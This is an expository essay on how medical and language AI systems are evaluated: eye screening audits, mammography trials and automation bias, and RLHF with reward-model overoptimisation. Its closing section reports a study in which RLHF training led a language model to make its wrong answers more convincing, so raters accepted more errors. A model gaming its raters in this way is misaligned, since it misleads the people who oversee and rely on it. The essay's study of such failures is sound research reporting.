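Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues found that specialists typically returned the results in one to two weeks, while the magazine reported waits of up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle return a result within ten minutes, before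 the patient left.

The system had done well on Thai photographs in an earlier test. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) used 25,326 photographs from the national programme, with adjudicated reference labels. The system found 97% of the cases that needed referral, with a specificity of 96%, while the programme's human graders found 74%, with a specificity of 98%. But the test included only gradable photographs.

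Beede and colleagues then visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months, watching nurses use the system and interviewing the staff. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures as ungradable. It was designed to reject dark or blurred images rather than grade them unreliably.

A rejected photograph caused more trouble for the patient than for the nurse. Under the original protocol, the patient had to visit a specialist on another day, which could mean losing a day's pay or finding someone with a car. Some nurses were sure that the rejected photograph showed a healthy eye and spent time retaking or editing it, hoping the system would accept it. Slow internet connections added to the delays because the system ran on remote computers. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning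 and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in two hours.

The nurses did see advantages in the system. Most could tell an abnormal retina from a normal one but couldn't say how severe the disease was, and some hoped to learn from the system. Others wanted to use its results as evidence when doctors dismissed their assessments. But a nurse who values the system for confirming her judgment may not question it when it makes the same mistake she does.

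During the study, the researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's records before anyone decided on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The change spared some patients a journey, but it gave some of the work back to the specialists whose time the system was meant to save.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) reports a larger Thai trial of Google's system, run from December 2018 to March 2020. Regional retina specialists reread every photograph as a precaution. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Clinics referred 31.5% of the 7,651 patients, a share few people would guess from the accuracy figure. The reasons for referral included suspected disease, ungradable photographs and poor eyesight.

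### Photographs left out of the score

A hypothetical clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have disease that needs a referral. The system rejects the photographs of 200 patients, 30 of whom have the disease. Among the other 800 patients, it finds 67 of the 70 who have the disease and correctly clears 694 of the 730 who don't. Its makers can report the result in three ways.

| What happens to the 200 rejected photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
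|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the score | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Counted as referrals | 97% | 77% | 79% |
| Counted as failures | 67% | 77% | 76% |

All three rows describe the same system on the same day. Leaving out the rejected photographs fairly measures how well the system reads clear ones. A clinic manager planning appointments needs the second row, provided that every rejected patient turns up for the specialist. If a third of the rejected patients don't make the journey, the programme loses ten of the 30 diseased patients among them and finds 87 of the 100.

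The proportion of photographs left out depends on who filters them. Krause and colleagues set aside 7% of their test photographs. *Replication study* (2018) tried to reproduce the 2016 results with public data. It cites an estimate that about 25% of the public photographs from EyePACS, the clinic network that supplied most of Google's photographs, were ungradable. In the study of variability among eye care providers, one reader rejected 3% of the photographs and another rejected 27%. A team can therefore raise its reported accuracy by choosing a strict reader to clean the test set.

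### An audit at Aravind

Aravind Eye Hospitals, in southern India, has used Google's system to screen more than 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked the system's work on a random sample of about 1% of these patients. They drew photographs from the system's records about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023. Three US ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 graded each photograph and adjudicated their differences. The final sample had one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites.

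The ophthalmologists found severe or proliferative retinopathy in 146 patients. The system's sensitivity for these grades was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded four of the 146 as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so the clinics referred all 146. The system failed to refer 3.7% of patients in the wider category of sight-threatening disease, which includes macular oedema. The patients it missed had oedema.

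The calculation leaves out photographs that the system rejected as ungradable. Four misses and a sensitivity of 97.0% imply about 133 cases, so the system probably rejected the other 13 or so. Those patients were still referred, because the clinics refer anyone with an ungradable eye. The rule worked as intended for them, but it also added referrals. The system rejected 20.9% of all the photographs, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists, and about a third of the photographs of people over 60.

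Unlike a curated test set, the random audit didn't select photographs for their quality or mixture of diseases, so its rejection rate and proportion of sick patients reflect what the clinics see. Only 3.7% of patients with gradable photographs had severe or proliferative disease, and when the system gave one of those two grades, it was right about half the time. The researchers drew photographs from throughout the four and a half years, so they also had a chance of noticing if a new camera or software update had made the system worse.

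The audit kept only photographs on which all three ophthalmologists reached a consensus. Any that remained in dispute after discussion were probably among the hardest. The ophthalmologists had only the same photographs as the system, so they couldn't detect disease at the edge of the retina, outside the frame, or oedema that had left no deposits. They also couldn't grade 596 of the eyes. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, though grading the photographs left less room to favour the system than choosing them would have.

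### What 146 cases can rule out

By the rule of three, finding no missed referrals in 146 severe cases only rules out a true miss rate above about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the screening programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe or proliferative disease, which assumes a miss rate of 0%. If the true rate were 1%, the programme would have missed about 220 people, and an audit of this size would still have had a 23% chance of finding no missed referrals.

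Patients can take more comfort in an all-clear. Judging by the published counts, the system cleared around 2,700 people in the sample, and the ophthalmologists found severe disease in none of them. The chance of severe disease after an all-clear is therefore below about 1 in 900, as far as doctors can tell from photographs.

The audit is weaker at finding a fault in one place or at one time. Its 146 severe cases average about three for each of the 45 sites, so a clinic with a badly adjusted camera could miss a third of its severe cases and still have about a 30% chance of showing no misses in the audit. The audit also includes about eight severe cases per quarter. If an update made the system miss one severe case in ten, a quarterly sample would contain no misses 43% of the time, and it would take nearly a year of samples to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

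Larger samples take a lot of grading because most patients are healthy. To bring the limit down from 2% to 0.1%, the ophthalmologists would need about 3,000 severe cases with none missed by the system. At the rate of severe cases found in this audit, they would have to grade about 93,000 photographs, each by three people. Auditors could save some of that work by sampling only patients whom the system had cleared, since every missed referral is among them, but they would then learn nothing about false alarms.

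### Eight systems on London's photographs

For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) invited 25 systems, including Google's, to a comparison on photographs from the National Health Service (NHS). Eight took part, but Google's did not. The team tested them on all the screening visits in North East London over two years, about 200,000 visits and 1.2 million photographs. The makers had not trained their systems on these photographs and could not see the human grades. The NHS would use such a system to pick out the visits that human graders need to look at, so a false alarm would add a few minutes of grading, not a trip to hospital.

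| System | Flagged, of visits with referable disease | Flagged, of visits with proliferative disease | Flagged, of visits with no referable disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% |

Some of the differences come from where the makers set their thresholds. MONA would save the graders far more work than NEC but miss more disease, mostly early retinopathy with signs of oedema. But thresholds can't explain why EyeArt found more disease than EyeCheckup and raised fewer false alarms. Buyers could not have learned this from the makers' own test results alone.

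These figures exclude eyes that the NHS graders had found ungradable. When Rudnicka and colleagues counted visits with such eyes as ones a system should flag, every system did worse, and MONA's figure fell from 84.2% to 75.2%. MONA had apparently cleared many photographs that human graders could not assess. Clearing such photographs can falsely reassure patients, though rejecting too many wastes their time, as happened in Thailand.

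Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems did as well as or better than the programme's first human graders on moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease. That conclusion depends on how the graders' success is measured. The first graders recommended referral for 95.4% of the moderate-to-severe cases, while the systems flagged between 96.7% and 99.8%. But a flag means only that the system detected some retinopathy or couldn't assess the photograph. The first graders had noted some retinopathy in 99.4% of those cases, a higher rate than several of the systems achieved.

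The reference labels also favour the human graders. A second person checks every photograph in which the first grader saw disease, but only 10% of those marked healthy. If the first grader missed disease in one of the other 90%, that mistake became the reference label, and a system that detected the disease was counted as giving a false positive.

Makers who expect a bad result can decline to take part. For the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, researchers in Tanzania started with 26 systems and ended with four that met their criteria and whose makers agreed to publication. Results can vary much more widely than they did in London. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), an Indian comparison, found sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%.

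### Why Google's system transferred to Aravind

Google's system was trained partly on photographs from Aravind, one of three Indian eye hospitals that Krause and colleagues list as sources, so the photographs it graded in southern India were not entirely unlike its training data. Two studies of other systems suggest how much this kind of match matters. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a system developed on hospital photographs of dilated eyes on pictures that field workers had taken with handheld cameras, going from house to house in India. The system recognised only 63% of the eyes that needed a referral. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* reports a sensitivity of 94% for a system trained on handheld photographs, although its test photographs came from the same project as its training photographs.

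The training photographs probably also offered weaker shortcuts than the pooled chest X-rays did. Most came from screening clinics that photographed healthy and diseased eyes with the same equipment, so recognising the clinic would not have helped a model grade the eyes much. The signs that define each grade are visible in the photograph, whereas a doctor diagnosing pneumonia also relies on symptoms and blood tests.

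Many grading errors don't change whether a patient is referred. A system that confuses severe disease with moderate still refers the patient correctly, which is why four grading mistakes at Aravind led to no missed referrals. To get usable photographs, the staff took up to three of each eye, and if none was good enough, they widened the pupil with drops and tried again. At many of the sites, an ophthalmologist also examined the patient or reviewed the case remotely. The audit doesn't show how much each of these contributed, and a clinic that used the system without the eye drops and the ophthalmologists might get a different result.

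An earlier version of the system had done less well in India. Brant and colleagues list a 2019 trial in which it found 89% of moderate or worse cases in one group of patients and 92% in another. Screening can also get harder after the first round, which finds the obvious cases and sends them for treatment. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* (2020) followed Thai patients through two rounds, two years apart. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 95.0% in the first round and 90.1% in the second.

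## Breast screening: radiologists who read alongside a system

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes offer one every year or two to women who mostly have no symptoms, and radiologists find cancer in roughly 5 of every 1,000 women screened. A radiologist normally still looks at each mammogram when a programme uses a system, so the outcome depends on how the system's output changes what the radiologist does. Researchers have studied this in small experiments with deliberately wrong advice and in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women.

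### Double reading and where a system fits in

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier meta-analysis, which found that the second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 extra readings. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In southern Sweden the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. In Germany the two work independently, and each reads hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Many countries don't have enough radiologists to sustain double reading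 easily.

A system can replace one of the two radiologists. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI did about as well as two radiologists, with fewer false positives. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes how the same study also tried AI as a third reader. The radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, and any mammogram above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

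Other programmes use a system for triage, to decide whether a mammogram needs one reader or two. A system can also mark suspicious spots on the image. An older generation of marking software disappointed radiologists. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, rose by 34% (possibly by chance) with no matching rise in detection of invasive cancers. The older software also caused more false alarms.

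Designers have to choose when to show radiologists the system's output. If radiologists see it only at the consensus meeting, it can't influence their first reading, but it also can't help them notice something they overlook during that reading.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) measured how strongly a wrong suggestion can sway a reader. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

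| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the beginners, but still less than half the time. The table has no comparison with unaided reading, so part of the gap between the results with right and wrong suggestions may exist because the right ones helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

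*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller study of brain scans, did compare reading with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

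This confirms the bias in beginners and suggests that experience can protect against it more than Dratsch's results imply. But 30 readings per group are too few to rule out a moderate effect on the experts. These figures also concern false alarms, where the reader can look at the marked spot and reject it, whereas a scan the system wrongly clears has no marked spot to check.

A system can also affect readers who don't change their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. If the AI and the trainee both overlooked the same cancer, the trainee would become more certain that the breast was healthy.

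### Missing what is rare

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear, even without a system to sway them. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a visual search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that later experiments also found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

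The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) recounts several attempts by Wolfe's team, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only method that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling people after each image whether they had been right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

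A good system's mistakes are rare in the same way. If 6 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer and a system misses 10% of the cancers, it misses about one cancer per 1,700 mammograms. A radiologist who checks every mammogram at 50 an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, will come across one of these missed cancers about every 33 hours of reading. If she overlooks 30% of them, as Wolfe's volunteers did, she will catch one about every 48 hours. That is probably optimistic, because the targets in Wolfe's hardest condition were about 17 times as common, and the cancers that a system misses may also be hard for people to see.

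A radiologist who accepted every all-clear from the system without looking at the mammogram would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Her daily experience would give her little reason to stop, and her colleagues would have trouble noticing. They would need about 170,000 mammograms to see how she handles 100 cancers the system missed.

If the makers improve the system so that it misses only 5% of cancers, its misses will come up half as often, and because of the low-prevalence effect the radiologist would probably be less likely to spot each one. So having a person check every output is a weak safeguard against the rare errors of a good system, and it gets weaker as the system improves. A programme could mix known cancers into the radiologists' work and tell them how they did, though this would cause more false alarms. It could also have them spend less time on the mammograms least likely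 to show cancer.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, took the second approach. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites either to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system. Only 0.2% of the women who came for screening opted out.

Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious spots. These marks were hidden by default, and the radiologists were instructed to turn them on only at the end of the reading. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

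Lång and colleagues checked the trial's safety after about 80,000 women had taken part. Cancers were spread very unevenly across the scores in the AI group.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists reading the low-score mammograms found cancer even less often than the reader in the worked example, about once per 100 hours at the same reading speed. The second readings went to the 7% of women who had 85% of the cancers that radiologists found.

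Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the results for everyone in the trial.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |

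The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

A biopsy settles whether a recalled woman has cancer, but doctors rarely do one on a woman whose mammogram looked normal. If the radiologist and Transpara both missed a tumour, the table above would not include it. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due.

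Counting interval cancers is an outcome check, in which researchers score the screening by what happened later instead of by another rater's judgment. Unlike the audit at Aravind, it doesn't depend on what is visible in the images. A growing tumour eventually causes symptoms whether or not anyone saw it on the mammogram, and the Swedish cancer registry records the diagnosis.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 in the control group (about 93). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result met that test fairly narrowly.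 The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that AI had reduced interval cancers, although it also quoted the researchers' statement that the trial was too small to show superiority.

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. The difference in sensitivity should be interpreted cautiously. Random assignment should have given the groups nearly equal numbers of cancers, but doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Radiologists with AI found 76 more at screening, and only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain some of the difference. The rest would be cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or would never have harmed the woman, and detecting either kind raises measured sensitivity. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely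 to be harmless, which is somewhat reassuring. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round of screening would be better evidence that the radiologists had caught them early.

Some interval cancers grow quickly after a screening and others can't be seen on a mammogram, so an interval cancer doesn't always mean that a radiologist made a mistake. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Researchers need human raters to identify the avoidable misses. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), two radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and classified them as true negatives, minimal signs or false negatives. The radiologists knew that each woman had developed cancer, which makes it easier to call a faint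 shadow suspicious.

Checking outcomes is also slow and requires very large numbers of women. The last woman joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out in January 2026. The two groups together had only about 175 interval cancers. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a real reduction in interval cancers of the size MASAI measured. The makers would probably have replaced the system before such a trial ended. The MASAI researchers plan to keep the mammograms to run newer versions on them, but this won't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

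### How the trial can succeed when readers are biased

Dratsch's experiment measured how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions, while MASAI measured results across all women, for most of whom a low score was correct. At the experiment's 30% error rate, its very experienced radiologists would rate about 71% of mammograms correctly. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists were just as easily swayed, they would rate nearly 82% correctly, within one percentage point of their score when every suggestion is correct. The bias would hardly affect the average, but it would be as strong as before for the few women with a wrong suggestion.

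MASAI's designers also tried to use the bias. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to search a mammogram more carefully if they knew it was high-risk, and to raise fewer false alarms if they knew it was low-risk. In the high-risk group, one mammogram in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis, so the low-prevalence effect should have been much weaker there. The laboratory results on rare targets therefore help explain why the trial worked.

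The radiologists didn't accept every alarm. Transpara flagged the riskiest 1.2% of mammograms, and the radiologists were told to recall the women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 38.9% of these women. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, which probably helped them judge the alarms, and they could form an opinion of the image before turning on Transpara's marks.

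There is less evidence about false reassurance. Radiologists may have found only six cancers among the 30,464 low-score women because there were few to find, or because a low score made them look less carefully. Data on interval cancers among those women would help distinguish between these explanations. The overall rate suggests that any harm from less careful reading was small or was offset by gains elsewhere. The comparison was with pairs of unaided radiologists, who missed about a quarter of cancers.

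The balance could change as radiologists come to trust the system more. The increase in cancers found was 20% in the safety analysis and 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists' trust may have grown as they saw the system's alarms confirmed. Lång and colleagues warn that this trust could turn into over-reliance. Radiologists soon learn whether a woman they recalled has cancer, but may wait up to two years to learn that they wrongly cleared someone, if they find out at all.

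### People with AI against either one alone

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, but not with AI alone, so it can't show whether the combination was better than the system. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

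People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23. The losses came in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as radiologists do when they decide whether to recall a patient. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

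The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

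It is less clear how to help people make that choice. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Across Vaccaro's experiments, neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found that only 10 of the same 74 papers had told participants the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations without this feedback, the human and system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.3, although this gain could be due to chance. No study had deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

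Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using almost entirely new studies. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the much smaller set of results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. MASAI's triage is a modest version of this, since Transpara set how many radiologists would read a mammogram and the radiologists decided whom to recall.

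AuntMinnie reports that AI alone was on a par with two radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, which gives some idea of how a system might perform without radiologists. To test this in a trial like MASAI, a programme would have to let software clear women whose mammograms no radiologist had read, and Lång and colleagues consider the ethics and legality of that unsettled.

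## Summaries and chatbot answers: choosing the better text

A system that summarises a document or answers a question can give many different outputs, whereas a radiologist reading a mammogram only has to decide whether to recall the woman. As with translation, someone usually has to read the system's output to judge it. Researchers often show a rater two texts and ask which is better, a judgment known as a preference rating. Developers also use these ratings to train systems, which then learn to produce whatever raters favour, including things they favour by mistake.

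### From comparisons to a trained summariser

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used posts from the discussion site Reddit, where many people summarize their own posts in one or two sentences. The researchers kept only posts on subjects that a general reader could follow, with summaries of roughly 20 to 35 words, which left 123,169 of about 3 million posts.

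Raters read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, a kappa of about 0.54. The researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The published collection has almost 65,000 comparisons.

Next, the researchers trained a reward model, which reads a post and a summary and returns a single number, the reward. No rater ever supplies that number. Training adjusts the model so that the summary the rater preferred tends to get the higher reward. The difference between two rewards gives a probability through the logistic function:

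P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If the rewards are equal, the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 50%. If A has a reward of 1.5 and B has 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 73%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which in this example is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. A confident wrong prediction therefore changes the model more than a confident right one.

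Finally, the researchers trained the summariser. It wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a training program made high-scoring summaries more likely. Such trial-and-error training is called reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the reward model scored the summaries in place of the raters, the researchers could train the summariser on far more text than people could read.

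The researchers also subtracted a penalty when the summariser strayed from its original behaviour:

total reward = reward − β × ln(probability under the new summariser / probability under the original)

If the new summariser is 100 times as likely as the original to write a given summary, the reward for that summary falls by 4.6β. A larger β keeps the summariser closer to the kind of text that raters compared.

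Raters preferred the trained system's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a system about ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from the trained systems writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for them by about 5 percentage points, but raters still preferred the summaries of a larger trained system about 65% of the time.

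ROUGE, a common automatic score, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the systems trained by imitation, but on only about 50%, the same as guessing, when the summaries came from the system trained on human feedback.

### Optimising too hard against the reward model

The summariser can write anything, but the reward model is an ordinary supervised system with the narrow task of picking the better of two summaries. Its developers can measure how often it agrees with raters on comparisons held out of training.

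Stiennon and colleagues' reward model agreed with human raters almost as often as the raters agreed with one another. On comparisons between summaries of news articles, a kind of text the model had not been trained on, the rates were 66.5% and 66.9%. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, so that it described the wrong person doing something, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When a rater had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The model had probably learned to treat length as a sign of quality, since a longer summary usually covers more of the post.

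To find out how far they could trust the rewards, the researchers trained several summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model, with smaller and larger penalties for straying. Raters then compared the results with the Reddit users' summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the quality predicted by the reward model kept rising while the raters' opinion of the summaries fell, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the most heavily optimised summariser wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of other posts also give the rough gist, but they contain the same misspellings and many end with "pls halp".

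The reward model had learned from comparisons between fairly normal summaries. Training to maximize its score then produced strange texts that no rater had compared. This distribution shift came from the training itself, whereas the shift with the chest X-rays came from using a system at a new hospital. The reward model's good results on held-out comparisons did not reveal this shift, because those summaries were normal too.

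Anyone who reads a few of these summaries can see that something has gone wrong. It would be much harder to notice that a system had learned to exploit the raters' mistakes.

### What raters notice and what they miss

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested how closely crowd workers read by asking them to guess whether a person or a machine had written stories, news articles and recipes of about 100 words. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and 49.9% when it was the newer GPT-3. People had written half of the texts in each case, so the second figure is no better than guessing.

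In a sample of 150 explanations, the workers commented on form, such as spelling and tone, nearly twice as often as on content. Form was often the wrong thing to check, because GPT-3 wrote fluently and its mistakes were more likely to be in the content. Clark and colleagues tried three kinds of brief training, including practice with explained examples, but none raised accuracy above about 55%. This result doesn't show that GPT-3 wrote as well as people. The workers earned $1.25 for judging five texts, and someone who had to cook from the recipes might have found more problems with them.

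An overall quality score can also give little weight to factual mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowd workers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5, and another marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while getting a fact wrong lowered it much less.

The researchers then gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, and checked a sample of the results themselves. Crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in the models' normal output, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts, which were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' checks were not neutral, since they knew what they were looking for, but that alone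 seems unlikely to explain why they and the crowd workers reached opposite results.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on many preference ratings, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts got the same quality scores. This is weak evidence that the training caused the assertiveness, because the models differed in many other ways. Two of the three researchers worked for Cohere, which made two of the models in the comparison.

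### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

If raters reward confident writing and overlook errors, training on their ratings could make a system more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing models before and after such training on two tasks.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five raters, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten university students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem and could run it on their own tests. People without time limits had supplied the reference answers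 for both tasks. The raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training, and earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on ratings of arguments like these, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbot answers. The researchers had too few ratings of programs to train a third, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest available tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

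Training the model made raters accept more of its outputs, by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points in the reading task and 14.3 in programming, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The table shows how often raters accepted the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training, and how often they misjudged outputs overall.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
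|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the model had trained on ratings of arguments, raters in the reading task were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random (50%).

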